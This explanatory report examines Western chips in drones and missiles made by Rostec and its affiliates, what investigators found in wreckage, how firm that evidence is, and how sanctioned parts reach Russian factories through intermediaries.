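# Western microelectronics in Rostec drones and Russia's efforts to replace them

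## What is Rostec, which drones and munitions are its own, and what do foreign chips do in them?

Rostec is a corporation wholly owned by the Russian state that owns or part-owns hundreds of companies making weapons, aircraft, engines and electronics. Vladimir Putin signed the law creating it in November 2007. Euromaidan Press estimates that it has roughly 700 to 800 enterprises and 500,000 to 700,000 employees. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, had catalogued 764 of those enterprises by September 2026, according to *российские ракеты и БПЛА получают компоненты от предприятий без санкций*, a Russian-language news item on HUR's announcement. Russian officials say Rostec accounts for 80% of the military equipment Russia uses in Ukraine. HUR's release *Ukraine’s Defence Intelligence Publishes Information on 243 Russian Enterprises within rostec Corporation* (2025) gives a more cautious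 figure of over half of Russia's arms production.

Russian weapons rely heavily on foreign microelectronics. *Silicon Lifeline*, a study by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues for the London defence institute RUSI, inspected equipment that Russia had fired at Ukraine or lost there. It traced the electronics to the US, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Switzerland, the Netherlands, the UK, France and Germany. Such parts are usually called "Western components". The term refers to the home of the brand, so an American company's chip may well have been made in Taiwan. How far these findings apply to Rostec depends on which weapons are its own, and that is not clear-cut for the best-studied drones.

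### The holdings that matter here

Rostec sits above a layer of holding companies, each of which groups the factories and design bureaus of one trade.

High Precision Systems' enterprises develop and build guided weapons, including the Iskander-M ballistic missile, the air-launched Kinzhal missile, the Pantsir-S air defence system and the Krasnopol guided artillery shell, according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine. United Aircraft Corporation, in which Rostec holds about 92%, builds Russia's Sukhoi and MiG fighters. It also develops the S-70, a large jet-powered strike drone, and the S-71, an air-launched missile.

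Ruselectronics, which Rostec owns outright, makes components, communications equipment and computing hardware that go into other companies' weapons. *The State Defense Committee has published a list of Russian enterprises*, from prm.ua, relays HUR's count of 155 enterprises in or under the holding. One of them supplies the units that process flight data in the Iskander-M, and another makes transformers for the same missile. KRET, Rostec's avionics holding, makes electric motors and navigation and control systems for drones, among many other products.

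The Kalashnikov Concern, famous for rifles, now also makes reconnaissance and attack drones, guided artillery munitions and landing boats. ArmyInform's *DIU publishes data on 39 enterprises belonging to the Russian Kalashnikov Concern* (2026) reports that HUR counts 39 enterprises in the concern and treats it like Rostec's other holdings. Formally, however, Rostec is a minority shareholder.

### Who owns Kalashnikov, and who owns the Lancet's maker

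In February 2018 Rostec sold 26% of the Kalashnikov concern to its director, Alexey Krivoruchko, and his company for more than 1.5 billion rubles. In its announcement, *Interest of Private Investors in Kalashnikov's Capital Increased to 75%* (2018), Rostec said it kept 25% plus one share. That stake is enough to block the largest decisions, such as reorganising the firm, which require a three-quarters majority under Russian company law. In November 2020 Alan Lushnikov, a former deputy transport minister, bought the other 75% minus one share from Krivoruchko, Reuters reported. A British government sanctions text from June 2022, reproduced by the Latvian data company Lursoft, still put Rostec's stake at 25% plus one share.

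That 2022 figure is the firmest for the current stake. More recent accounts mention control but give no percentages. A sanctions text on Lushnikov in the OpenSanctions database names him as the largest shareholder but also describes the concern as directly controlled by Rostec. Vesti's *В концерне "Калашников" заявили, что не работают с недружественными странами* reports that Lushnikov told the head of the state news agency TASS in August 2026 that the state controls Kalashnikov and that the concern follows state policy. "State-controlled" therefore seems a fair description, but "state-owned", which some trade publications use, overstates what the share register shows.

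ZALA Aero, of Izhevsk, is one step further removed from Rostec. It makes the Lancet, a small attack drone that circles until its operator picks a target, then dives into it. Army Technology lists its take-off weight as 12 kg, its range as 40 km and its flight time as 40 minutes. Rostec said Kalashnikov held 51% of ZALA in 2018. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's current register entry, *JOINT STOCK COMPANY CONCERN KALASHNIKOV*, lists the concern's stake in CST LLC, which makes the Lancet, as 49%. The British sanctions entry in Lursoft's *Lists of sanctions* has the same figure.

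The two percentages may not measure the same thing. *LIMITED LIABILITY COMPANY CST* (2025), from Ukraine's defence intelligence agency, HUR, describes CST as one company within a wider Zala Aero Group and Kalashnikov as one of its founders, so a change from 51% to 49% does not necessarily mean that Kalashnikov sold anything. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, calls the chief designer, Aleksandr Zakharov, the owner of ZALA. HUR's March 2026 release, as summarised in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones*, calls ZALA "affiliated" with Kalashnikov, a word that seems careful given these differing accounts.

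Multiplying the two stakes gives Rostec an indirect interest of about 12% in the company that builds the Lancet. The commercial tie is closer, because Rostec's arms-export company, Rosoboronexport, markets the drone abroad. The Lancet is best described as the product of a Rostec affiliate, so findings about it are weaker evidence of Rostec's own purchasing than findings about an Iskander would be.

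| Weapon | Maker | Relation to Rostec |
|---|---|---|
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | High Precision Systems | Rostec holding |
| Krasnopol guided shell | High Precision Systems, with autopilot and other units from Kalashnikov | Rostec holdings |
| S-70 drone, S-71 air-launched missile | United Aircraft Corporation | Rostec subsidiary (about 92%) |
| Kub-10ME attack drone | Kalashnikov Concern | Rostec held 25% plus one share in 2022; state-controlled |
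| Lancet attack drone | ZALA Aero (CST LLC) | Affiliate: Kalashnikov holds 49% of CST |
| Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone | Special Technology Centre | Not Rostec |
| Geran attack drones | Alabuga | Not Rostec |

### Two much-studied drones that are not Rostec's

Much of the published evidence on foreign chips concerns the drones in the last two rows. The Orlan-10 is a reconnaissance drone from the Special Technology Centre, a St Petersburg company. The Geran family began as copies of the Iranian Shahed, and a plant in the Alabuga economic zone in Tatarstan builds them.

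These drones show which parts a Russian weapons maker can get, although the parts in a Geran don't show what is in an Iskander. The same few parts keep turning up. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso's analysis for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, reports that the Lancet uses the same brand of satellite receiver as the Orlan-10 and the Shahed-136. It also links the Lancet's Nvidia computer to the M5, a reconnaissance drone that Albatross, another non-Rostec firm, builds at Alabuga. HUR has since found a similar module in one version of the Geran-2. Several of the Lancet's parts were sold openly by resellers and on the Chinese wholesale site Alibaba, where a Rostec plant's supplier can buy as easily as Alabuga's can.

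Rostec also supplies parts to other firms. A KRET company supplies inertial navigation systems for the Orion, a drone made by Kronstadt, which is not part of Rostec. A strict line between Rostec's electronics and those of other firms would therefore be somewhat artificial.

### What each chip does

The Lancet drone has a satellite navigation module from the Swiss firm u-blox that can use American, European, Russian and Chinese satellites. The module's receiver chip calculates its position from differences in how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. These signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out, and a "spoofer" can imitate them to give the drone a false position. The u-blox module has some built-in resistance to both. Stronger protection requires several antennas and a fast processor that combines their signals to cancel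 whatever arrives from the jammer's direction. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can reconfigure after manufacture, is well suited to this processing. Faragasso found no separate anti-jamming unit in the Lancets of 2023, whereas the Shahed-136 had one.

Flight control needs much simpler hardware. A microcontroller, a small, cheap chip running one fixed program, reads gyroscopes, accelerometers and pressure sensors many times a second. It compares the drone's actual orientation with the intended one and controls how far small motors move the control surfaces. The drone can also use these sensors to navigate during a short loss of satellite signal, though the position error grows with every second.

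A brushless propeller motor has no mechanical contacts to switch the current between its coils, so power transistors do the switching and another microcontroller sets the timing. Voltage regulators lower the battery's output to the few volts that chips tolerate. The Lancet's motor was an AXI 5330 from a Czech company that sells to model-aircraft hobbyists. Someone had taped over the logo on some recovered examples. The manufacturer said that it had stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and that the motor had probably come through a third party. The battery was the only part that Faragasso could trace to a Russian company, although ZALA says it makes the airframe and camera itself.

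In the radio link, a transceiver chip turns data into radio signals and back, an amplifier extends their range, and an FPGA or signal processor encodes the data and handles any frequency hopping. The Lancet relies on this link because, according to HUR, an operator steers the munition in real time by watching its video.

The video comes from an image sensor, the light-sensitive chip behind the lens. A thermal camera needs a different sensor that responds to heat. Mandal (2026), in *DSA 2026*, reports that ZALA now offers thermal imaging on the export Lancet. ZALA says it makes its own camera, but that does not establish who makes the sensor inside it.

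The most powerful chip handles image processing. Lancets have carried the Jetson TX2, a credit-card-sized module that Nvidia designed for robots and other machines that must run AI on board. Software on such a module can detect a vehicle in the video, track it from frame to frame, and continually send course corrections to the autopilot. In principle, the drone can then finish its dive after jamming has cut off the operator.

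How well this works in the Lancet is less certain than the presence of the module. Faragasso and Army Technology both say the drone finds or tracks targets autonomously, but HUR said in 2026 that an operator guides the Lancet and that the Russians are "attempting to introduce" elements of autonomy. At the DSA exhibition in April 2026, a Rosoboronexport representative told Mandal about AI-based detection and tracking on the Z-16E, the reconnaissance drone that flies with the export Lancet. Kalashnikov claims its own Kub-10ME has an AI-supported seeker, but Rozouvan (2026) reported in August, in *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline'*, that the concern's chief executive was still describing that drone as about to reach the front.

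A ballistic missile contains many of the same kinds of chip as a drone because it also needs navigation, control and fast signal processing, although it has no propeller and no operator watching a video feed.

### Easy to buy, hard to replace

Nearly everything in this inventory is an ordinary commercial product. Microcontrollers, regulators, power transistors and memory chips go into cars and washing machines by the billion, and many companies make them, including Chinese ones. An engineer who loses access to one can usually keep the weapon in production by choosing another, redrawing part of the circuit board and adapting the code, which takes weeks or months.

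FPGAs and embedded AI modules are harder to replace, mostly because of software. Engineers write an FPGA design with one manufacturer's tools and tune it to that manufacturer's chips. Two American brands, Xilinx and Altera, have long dominated the upper end of the market. Vision software written for a Jetson also depends on Nvidia's libraries. Faragasso sees the Nvidia modules as a possible choke point for other reasons, namely that Western companies may be the only makers of some of these parts and that the modules' AI and processing power is highly useful for autonomous targeting. Some radio-frequency chips, especially fast and precise converters between analogue and digital signals, are also hard to replace because few firms can make them well.

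Parts that are hard to replace can still be easy to get, however. A Jetson is a catalogue item that university students buy for robotics projects. Export controls would be easier to enforce if the critical parts in a drone were rare, specialised and easy to trace, but they mostly aren't.

### The export controls

The EU imposed its arms embargo on 31 July 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea. It banned arms sales to Russia, and sales of "dual-use" goods (civilian products with recognised military applications) to military buyers or for military purposes. Many of the cheap chips in a drone fell below the dual-use threshold, and a civilian distributor could still buy much of what was above it. The US sanctioned Kalashnikov the same year.

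After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, the US required licences for a far wider range of electronics, including many goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The EU banned dual-use exports to any buyer in Russia, civilian or military, and added a further list of technology that might strengthen the Russian defence sector. Both sets of rules still build on the older texts. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/394* (2025) amends the 2014 decision and, according to a companion EU regulation, brought 53 more organisations under the tightest restrictions.

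Customs officers needed something simpler than technical thresholds, so the US, the EU, the UK and Japan agreed on a shared list of "common high priority items", goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programmes (US Treasury, 2023). The list uses the six-digit codes that already appear on customs declarations worldwide. By early 2024 it held 50 codes in four tiers. The top tier has four codes, all for integrated circuits: processors and controllers, memories, amplifiers, and a catch-all for the rest. The list is easy to apply, but an inspector can learn little from it about which shipments matter most, because a two-dollar microcontroller and a costly FPGA can share a tier.

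Governments also blacklist particular buyers, but they have done so more slowly. The US Commerce Department added ZALA Aero to its Entity List on 2 November 2023, twenty months into the invasion, JD Supra reported. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on that list. When HUR published its list of 155 Ruselectronics enterprises, almost half, including the maker of the Iskander's transformers, were not under sanctions from any coalition country, prm.ua reported.

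## What have investigators found inside these weapons, and how firm is the evidence?

Most of what outsiders know about the electronics in Russian weapons comes from wreckage in Ukraine. Specialists take apart weapons Russia has fired or lost and record the markings on the chips. Their lists are good evidence of which companies' chips Russian engineers design around, but much weaker evidence of how many parts Russia buys or who sold them.

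### From wreckage to a parts list

How much investigators can learn depends on the state of the wreckage. A drone brought down by jamming may be almost whole, but a missile that reached its target leaves fragments. Byrne and colleagues warn that their parts lists for some systems are incomplete for this reason.

Technicians then open the modules. In the 9M727, a cruise missile that the Iskander system launches, the radar computer sits in a sealed metal case that shields it from vibration and electromagnetic interference. The circuit boards inside hold the chips. Most chips carry a logo and a part number that identifies the exact model, and some also have a batch or date code. For example, Byrne and colleagues list an STM32F103VC in the Orlan-10 (not a Rostec drone). That part number belongs to a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian company headquartered in Switzerland.

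Analysts compare each number with the manufacturers' catalogues. Byrne and colleagues could not match a small share of their numbers, possibly because the products had been discontinued. Other parts had too little legible information. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in September 2026 that Ukraine records every component and its serial number from the debris of jet-powered Shahed drones (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components*, 2026).

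The manufacturer can sometimes trace a part further, because its sales records may show which distributor bought a given batch, but manufacturers rarely answer publicly. Yurchenko reports in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) that the Kyiv Independent and its partners sent manufacturers pictures of parts from one drone, and that none of the three companies named explained how its parts had got there.

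### Silicon Lifeline

RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline*, published in August 2022, covers 27 weapons, radios and other systems that Ukraine recovered between February and the end of June that year. The researchers built a database from technical assessments of these systems. They also inspected a large sample of them in Ukraine and checked the parts against the manufacturers' descriptions.

Byrne and colleagues counted at least 450 distinct foreign components, 318 of them from American companies. On the day of publication, Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022) gave the American figure as 317. The difference probably comes from a same-day correction in which RUSI moved the computer maker Gumstix from the German column to the American one. Companies from Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, China and Singapore accounted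 for another 77 parts, and European companies for at least 55. A few of the 450 are therefore not "Western" in the usual sense, though the great majority are. Two American companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of the total.

The study is only partial evidence that Russia evades sanctions, though it is often cited as proof. Russia had built these weapons before the 2022 controls took effect, and many of the chips were ordinary products that a civilian buyer in Russia could legally import. MacAskill (2022), in *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts*, notes that many cost only a few dollars. The better evidence of evasion is 81 components on the American dual-use list, most of which would have needed an export licence. Byrne and colleagues also found chips that appeared to date from 2018 and 2019 in a Kalibr, a cruise missile made outside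 Rostec. By then the US and the EU had been restricting sales to the Russian military for about four years.

The study best documents how far Russian designers had come to depend on foreign chips before the war. A Russian company that wants to use a foreign part in military equipment must show the defence ministry that no domestic substitute exists. In principle, then, Russian industry had no substitute for any foreign chip in a recent design at the time.

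### The Iskander's computer and the Kub's fuze

The 9M727 gives the clearest link to a Rostec factory. In the last part of its flight, a television guidance system helps it find the target, and the Baget-62-04 computer processes the picture. Byrne and colleagues found Western microprocessors, FPGAs and memory chips in this computer. They also found annual reports in which the management of the Metallist plant in Serpukhov stated that it had produced 222 Baget-62-04s for the Iskander-M in 2013. By December 2021 the plant belonged to High Precision Systems, the Rostec holding responsible for the Iskander-M.

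The Baget family came from a Russian effort, after the Soviet collapse, to build military computers at home and rely less on foreign suppliers. In this model, at least, the Russian contribution was mainly design and assembly.

The missile is only partly a Rostec product. Byrne and colleagues trace the makers of its electronics to both Rostec and Almaz-Antey, Russia's other big state-owned arms group, and connect some versions of the radar computer with Almaz-Antey. MacAskill reports that one 9M727 contained 31 foreign components, but that number does not separate the two groups' work.

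*Silicon Lifeline* also covers the KUB-BLA, an earlier attack drone in Kalashnikov's Kub family. It contained STM32 microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics. Its flight controller used pressure sensors and a microcontroller from the Dutch company NXP, and the microcontroller was subject to American export controls. In the electronic fuze, the researchers found a Texas Instruments chip for CAN, a data network originally developed for cars. The propeller came from Aero-Naut, a German company that supplies model-aircraft builders, and a hobby shop could have supplied much of the drone apart from its fuze and warhead.

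### The Lancet and the S-71M

The published evidence on the Lancet is less direct. Faragasso worked from images and information that other people had posted online. Ukrainian media revealed the drone's Jetson TX2 in March 2023. The u-blox navigation module appears in a Ukrainian military manual on jamming the Lancet. One of the study's sources also names a Xilinx Zynq, which combines a processor and an FPGA on one chip. Faragasso compiled these findings and identified the model of the Czech motor, but the study should not count as a second, independent teardown.

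HUR had better access to the hardware. Its March 2026 release lists 62 components found across the Lancet and the Scalpel, an unrelated attack drone, so the figure does not show that a Lancet contains 62 foreign parts.

The S-71M Monochrome is better evidence about Rostec itself because its developer, United Aircraft Corporation, is a Rostec subsidiary. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (HUR) announced in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* that its specialists had identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin in this new air-launched cruise missile. The announcement includes a photograph of the module. Nvidia began selling the Orin generation only in 2022, so this part almost certainly reached Russia after the full-scale invasion began. The find is much better evidence of recent supply to Rostec than anything in *Silicon Lifeline*, although it does not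 show how many modules United Aircraft Corporation has.

The same release listed 35 newly identified components. They include parts of the homing seeker in the Kinzhal, another Rostec missile, but also parts from two of Alabuga's Geran drones. The total therefore covers several weapons, as does the one for the Lancet and the Scalpel.

### Does a Jetson make a weapon autonomous?

A Jetson can recognise targets, but it can also compress video, stabilise the picture or work out the weapon's position by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Finding one suggests that the designers wanted far more computing power than an autopilot needs, but investigators cannot tell from the hardware alone what they used it for. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine said only that the module in the S-71M "may indicate" the use of AI.

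Faragasso is less consistent about the Lancet. In the study's key findings, Faragasso states that the drone can seek and track objects autonomously, alone or in groups, but in the main text calls it only "purported" to have AI capabilities and cites a Forbes article to support the claim about group attacks. Faragasso also describes a more limited role for the module, which helps the drone identify possible targets and passes the information to an operator on the ground. That fits HUR's account of an operator-guided Lancet.

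Ordinary tracking software can follow a vehicle reasonably well once the operator has selected it. Choosing a target without help is much harder, because the software has to tell a tank from a tractor, a decoy or a wreck.

The software stored on a Jetson module would be much better evidence than the module itself. An investigator with an intact module might be able to copy its memory, find the recognition program and run it on test video. Neither Faragasso nor the August release on the S-71M reports such a test. Based on the evidence published so far, the Lancet probably has some automatic tracking, though this is only a guess for the S-71M, and the Lancet's ability to find and choose targets without an operator remains unproven.

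### Reading a date code

Many chips carry a date code, often four digits for the year and week of manufacture. A recent example comes from a Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down over Kyiv Oblast on 12 August 2026. This jet-powered drone comes from Alabuga and is not a Rostec product. Yurchenko describes a Ukrainian intelligence report on the wreckage. According to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), the drone held at least 98 foreign components, but only 12 had markings that showed their age. Seven of those dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024.

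One of the 12 was a small power diode marked Vishay, an American company, with the code 2607, which stands for the seventh week of 2026, in mid-February. A microcontroller marked STMicroelectronics had the code 2606, one week earlier, and an inscription that pointed to assembly and testing in Malaysia. The newest parts were timing chips, apparently from the American company CTS, with dates as late as March.

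A chip made in March 2026 reached Kyiv Oblast in a finished weapon at most five and a half months later, so it cannot have come from a stockpile built up before the war. In that time it left the factory, passed through however many traders handled it, and was mounted on a circuit board.

The inference depends on the markings being genuine. Dishonest chip dealers sometimes sand down old chips and print newer dates on them. That seems unlikely here, because parts from three brands carry dates within a few weeks of each other. A more serious limit is that 12 parts from one drone reveal little about the age of the other 86, let alone about a different manufacturer's supplies. The Jetson Orin supports a similar argument for Rostec, but a product's launch year is a much less precise date than a week code.

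Old date codes are harder to interpret. In the 9M727's radar computer, Byrne and colleagues found Texas Instruments signal processors dated between 1988 and 1990, next to Soviet-made chips. They infer that the computer probably dates from the late 1980s or early 1990s. A factory can also store chips for years before using them, so a date code shows only the earliest possible date of assembly.

### Totals that count different things

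News reports give totals ranging from a few hundred foreign components to more than 100,000. These totals cover different things, so they do not measure the growth of Russia's dependence.

*Silicon Lifeline* counted 450 "types" of component, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022), so a model of microcontroller found in four drones counted once. HUR's War&Sanctions database has 5,816 entries for 202 weapons, or about 29 per weapon, and the same chip can appear under several weapons. YAC News reports that Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office has another catalogue, with more than 16,000 components.

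The largest figure came from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who said in October 2025 that the drones and missiles Russia had fired in a single night contained 102,785 foreign-made components. Attack drones accounted for 100,688 of them, which is exactly 203 for each of the 496 drones that Ukraine's air force counted. Officials had evidently multiplied a standard parts list by the number of drones rather than counting parts in wreckage, so the total is a reasonable estimate of scale but less precise than it looks.

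| Figure | What it counts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | Distinct models of component | 27 systems from February to June 2022 |
| 5,816 | Database entries | 202 weapons |
| More than 16,000 | Components in a prosecutors' catalogue | Russian weapons in general |
| 102,785 | Individual pieces, estimated | Weapons fired in one night |

### How far to trust the teardowns

These accounts are less independent of one another than they look, because Ukraine controls access to most of the wreckage. RUSI's researchers worked in Ukraine, Yurchenko relied on intelligence reports, and a senior Ukrainian security official presented the 9M727's chips to Reuters. Ukraine is also a party to the war and wants tighter sanctions, an aim that Defence Intelligence of Ukraine states in its release on the S-71M.

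The basic finding still seems solid. RUSI staff handled many of the weapons themselves, and customs records show that companies in Russia imported the same chip models. Byrne and colleagues had also seen internal Russian government assessments that stressed a heavy reliance on certain foreign manufacturers. Ukraine could exaggerate individual finds but would struggle to invent all of this evidence.

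Numbers and percentages are less reliable than the basic finding because the samples are not random. Investigators examine weapons whose parts are still readable after landing, which probably favours drones over ballistic missiles. HUR decides which finds to publish, and a new missile with an Nvidia module is more newsworthy than another ordinary Lancet. The share of American chips on a published list is therefore not a reliable estimate of their share in Rostec's production. A short list for a weapon may mean only that little of it survived.

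Markings can also be unreliable. Some logos are taped over, like those on the Lancet's motors, and counterfeit chips are common on the grey market. Byrne and colleagues assumed that most of their parts were genuine and suggested X-ray analysis as a future check, which would let an engineer compare the inside of a suspect chip with that of a real one. If a chip were fake, the company named on it would not be responsible for it, but this would matter less for assessing Russia's dependence, since the weapon's circuit would still need a chip that behaves like the original.

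Even a genuine marking does not identify the seller. Byrne and colleagues took 204 semiconductor part numbers from recovered weapons and searched customs data for exports of the same products to Russia. They found 2,744 shipments to 286 recipients, including Russian subsidiaries of Western companies that were probably using the chips for civilian purposes. A matching shipment can therefore, at best, identify a possible source of the chips in the weapons.

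SIM cards are much easier to trace than microcontrollers, because a phone company keeps a record of each one. Yurchenko established that eight prepaid cards from a Lithuanian operator, which Ukraine recovered from drones launched in 2025, had been bought and activated in 2024. Once the first distributor has sold a microcontroller, its history is scattered across the invoices of every company that handled it.

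## How do controlled parts still reach Russian factories?

A chip usually changes owners several times on its way into a Russian weapon. The manufacturer sells it to a distributor, who sells it to a trader in a country that doesn't apply the sanctions. The trader ships it to an importer in Russia, and the importer supplies the weapons maker, sometimes through a second Russian dealer. Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says American and European parts usually pass through "three or four intermediaries" in third countries, according to YAC News. Each seller knows the next buyer, but few know much about where the chip goes after that.

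### Where sellers lose sight of the buyer

The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* (2026) traces one part unusually far: a rotary encoder, a tiny sensor that measures how far a shaft has turned, made by the Austrian company ams-OSRAM. HUR found it in a Geran-2 that came down in Ukraine in 2025 without exploding. The drone came from the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, which belongs to Almaz-Antey rather than Rostec. According to ams-OSRAM, the sensor went to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024 and then to one in China, which ams-OSRAM considered the end user. The contract prohibited military use.

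The encoder was inside a servo drive, a motor unit of the kind that moves control surfaces. Leaked Russian customs records contain no ams-OSRAM products after early 2024, so the reporters think a Chinese company probably built the encoder into a servo and sold the servo to Russia. The same drone had a Bosch spark plug. Bosch made it in China in 2024 and sold it there, and HUR says it entered Russia inside a Chinese engine. A search of customs data for either part would miss shipments like these.

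Manufacturers lose track of their parts early because they sell so many. Infineon, the German chipmaker whose transistors are common in Geran drones, produces around 30 billion chips a year. It told Oshuev and Berdnyk (*Ukraine war*, 2026) that it could hardly control how a product was resold over its lifetime. TDK Electronics said that distributors get small orders from laboratories and even private individuals, and that nobody can fully trace those parts afterwards.

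Infineon's distribution agreements forbid resale to Russia, and every delivery note repeats the ban. But the ban binds only the companies that accept it, and a wholesaler who buys surplus stock two sales later may never have seen the agreement. According to customs data in the Kyiv Independent's investigation, more than 20 Russian trading companies imported Infineon products in 2024 from wholesalers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey. Christopher Cytera of CEPA, a Washington research institute, says checks on buyers beyond the first tier of distributors are thin or non-existent.

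An end-user certificate is a buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods. RUSI's 2022 study found that Russian procurement often relied on false ones, as IOE&IT's *Western parts found in Russian weapons in Ukraine* reported. Some sellers continued even when they had accurate information. B4Ukraine's *EU Technology-Trade Sanctions on Russia* describes a European exporter that kept supplying navigation components to a Russian distributor after receiving a list of end users that included Russia's leading maker of armed medium-range drones.

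The countries that parts pass through on their way to Russia have changed during the war. Kazakhstan's microelectronics exports to Russia rose from about $250,000 in 2021 to more than $18 million in 2022. China and Hong Kong have since become by far the largest route in the customs records that the Kyiv Independent and its partners reviewed, with small amounts coming through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kyrgyzstan, Thailand and India. Hong Kong's government enforces only UN sanctions, and the UN has not imposed sanctions of this kind on Russia. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that seven traders based in Hong Kong and mainland China shipped military-use technology from more than 20 European manufacturers to Russian importers.

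Viktor Winkler, a German sanctions lawyer, doubts that third countries matter so much for German parts. He told Oshuev and Berdnyk that criminal front companies in Germany increasingly buy from manufacturers and supply Russia directly. HUR also assumes that most German transistors are first ordered by a front company in Germany, though it thinks some then travel through third countries. Both views are assumptions, and the customs records are firmer evidence for the China route. But smuggled goods wouldn't appear in those records, so the records and the assumptions may concern different shipments.

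### The Orlan-10's suppliers

RUSI has published two investigations that give names and sums for supply chains like these. The first, *The Orlan Complex* (Byrne, Watling and colleagues, 2022), examines the Orlan-10, a drone made by the Special Technology Centre (STC), which is not part of Rostec. Working with Reuters and the Russian outlet iStories, the researchers compared parts lists from captured drones with commercial data on individual shipments. They also used bank records, company registers, patents and an American court file.

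STC had paid tens of millions of dollars to SMT-iLogic, a St Petersburg company that imported foreign components, and did not appear to import any itself. Two of STC's shareholders, both scientists at a military signals academy, had helped found SMT-iLogic, but their names disappeared from its records in August 2017. Another SMT-iLogic shareholder was still named on STC's patents, including one from 2018 for a radio-locating device that its inventors had tested with an Orlan-10. The US had sanctioned STC in December 2016 but had not yet sanctioned SMT-iLogic, so a foreign supplier that checked only its customer's name against a sanctions list would have found no match.

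Before the invasion, one supplier was Igor Kazhdan, a Russian-American businessman in Florida. Between October 2020 and February 2022, his company IK Tech sent more than 1,300 small Gumstix computers to SMT-iLogic and a second St Petersburg importer, Device Consulting. RUSI found the same model in the unit that controls an Orlan-10's payload. American prosecutors accused Kazhdan of shipping hundreds of export-controlled items without a licence.

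Hong Kong companies then became the main suppliers. The largest, Asia Pacific Links, belongs to a Russian national, Anton Trofimov, and supplied 25% of SMT-iLogic's imports in 2022. From 2019 to 2021 it shipped just over $10 million of components to Russian companies, more than half of it to SMT-iLogic and Device Consulting. After the invasion it sent those two companies over $9 million of components in less than ten months. The shipments included u-blox navigation modules, more Gumstix computers and at least 800 export-controlled cellular modules. Investigators have found parts of all these types in Orlan-10s.

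The evidence is weakest for the last step, from SMT-iLogic to STC. Byrne and colleagues had no delivery note showing a particular chip passing between the two companies, and they wrote only that SMT-iLogic was "likely" buying for STC. But the payments, shared personnel and matching parts would be hard to explain any other way.

*How Western Tech Entered Russia's Drone-Production Pipeline, Before and After the Invasion* (Kiyan and Bacic, 2025), an analysis of trade records for the data company Kharon, covers the later history of this network. The US sanctioned SMT-iLogic in May 2023, and the EU followed in February 2024. In September 2023, the US added SMT-iLogic's last direct German supplier, Industrial Components Weirich, to its Entity List, months after the supplier's last recorded shipment. German authorities arrested an alleged supplier of Russian drone parts in August 2023, according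 to RUSI's *Germany arrests alleged Russia drone supplier* (2023).

New suppliers had already appeared by then. New Idea, a company in Guangzhou, sent more than 1,900 shipments to SMT-iLogic between the invasion and August 2023. Margiana, a Turkish company, sent more than 750 and continued until December 2023, although the US had sanctioned it in September. Futrevo, an Indian company, supplied more than $1.4 million of high-priority items before the US sanctioned it in 2024. SMT-iLogic's trade shrank after it came under sanctions itself, but it still obtained parts from major Western brands.

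### Compel's imports through Munich and Hong Kong

RUSI's second investigation, *In Plain Sight* (2023), examined Compel, one of Russia's largest microelectronics distributors. Byrne, Karlovskyi and Somerville worked with the Dutch programme Nieuwsuur and the German programme ARD MONITOR, using trade data, payment records and company registers from several countries. Boris Rudyak founded Compel in Moscow in 1993, and many of its customers are ordinary businesses.

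Compel imported an average of $32.2 million of microelectronics and related goods a year from 2019 to 2021. In the first seven months of 2023 it imported about $29 million, a rate of roughly $50 million a year. These imports included thousands of shipments of products made by companies that had stopped selling to Russia, such as Texas Instruments, NXP and STMicroelectronics.

WWSemicon in Munich and Finder Technology in Hong Kong supplied most of Compel's imports. *In Plain Sight* gives their combined share as 65% or more since 2022 in one passage and over 98% after the invasion in another. In June and July 2023, Finder shipped Compel over $1.1 million of goods under nine customs codes that the US had just marked as high priority.

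Both suppliers were closely tied to Compel. Oleg Shtots, a Russian national, co-founded both in 2005, and Finder's 2023 corporate documents still listed Shtots as sole shareholder. WWSemicon's owners included several former Compel employees, one of them Rudyak's daughter. Before the invasion, 98% of WWSemicon's exports to Russia went to Compel and another Rudyak company. Rudyak told Nieuwsuur that WWSemicon was not part of Compel's network. WWSemicon said it had stopped supplying Compel "long ago", though trade records show shipments as late as July 2023.

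Lost visibility explains this case less well than it explains the Austrian sensor, because the foreign sellers appear to have known their Russian customer very well. Part of the trade also ran through an EU member state. The US sanctioned Compel in July 2023, and Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and STMicroelectronics later disappeared from its catalogue. By December 2023, only the US and Ukraine had sanctioned the company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russian distributor allegedly continues to deliver Western microelectronics* (2024) reports that Compel and WWSemicon responded to the investigation, while Finder did not.

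### What Rostec itself buys

Little is publicly known about Rostec's own purchases. None of these investigations produced a customs declaration or contract showing a Rostec company buying a controlled chip from a foreign seller.

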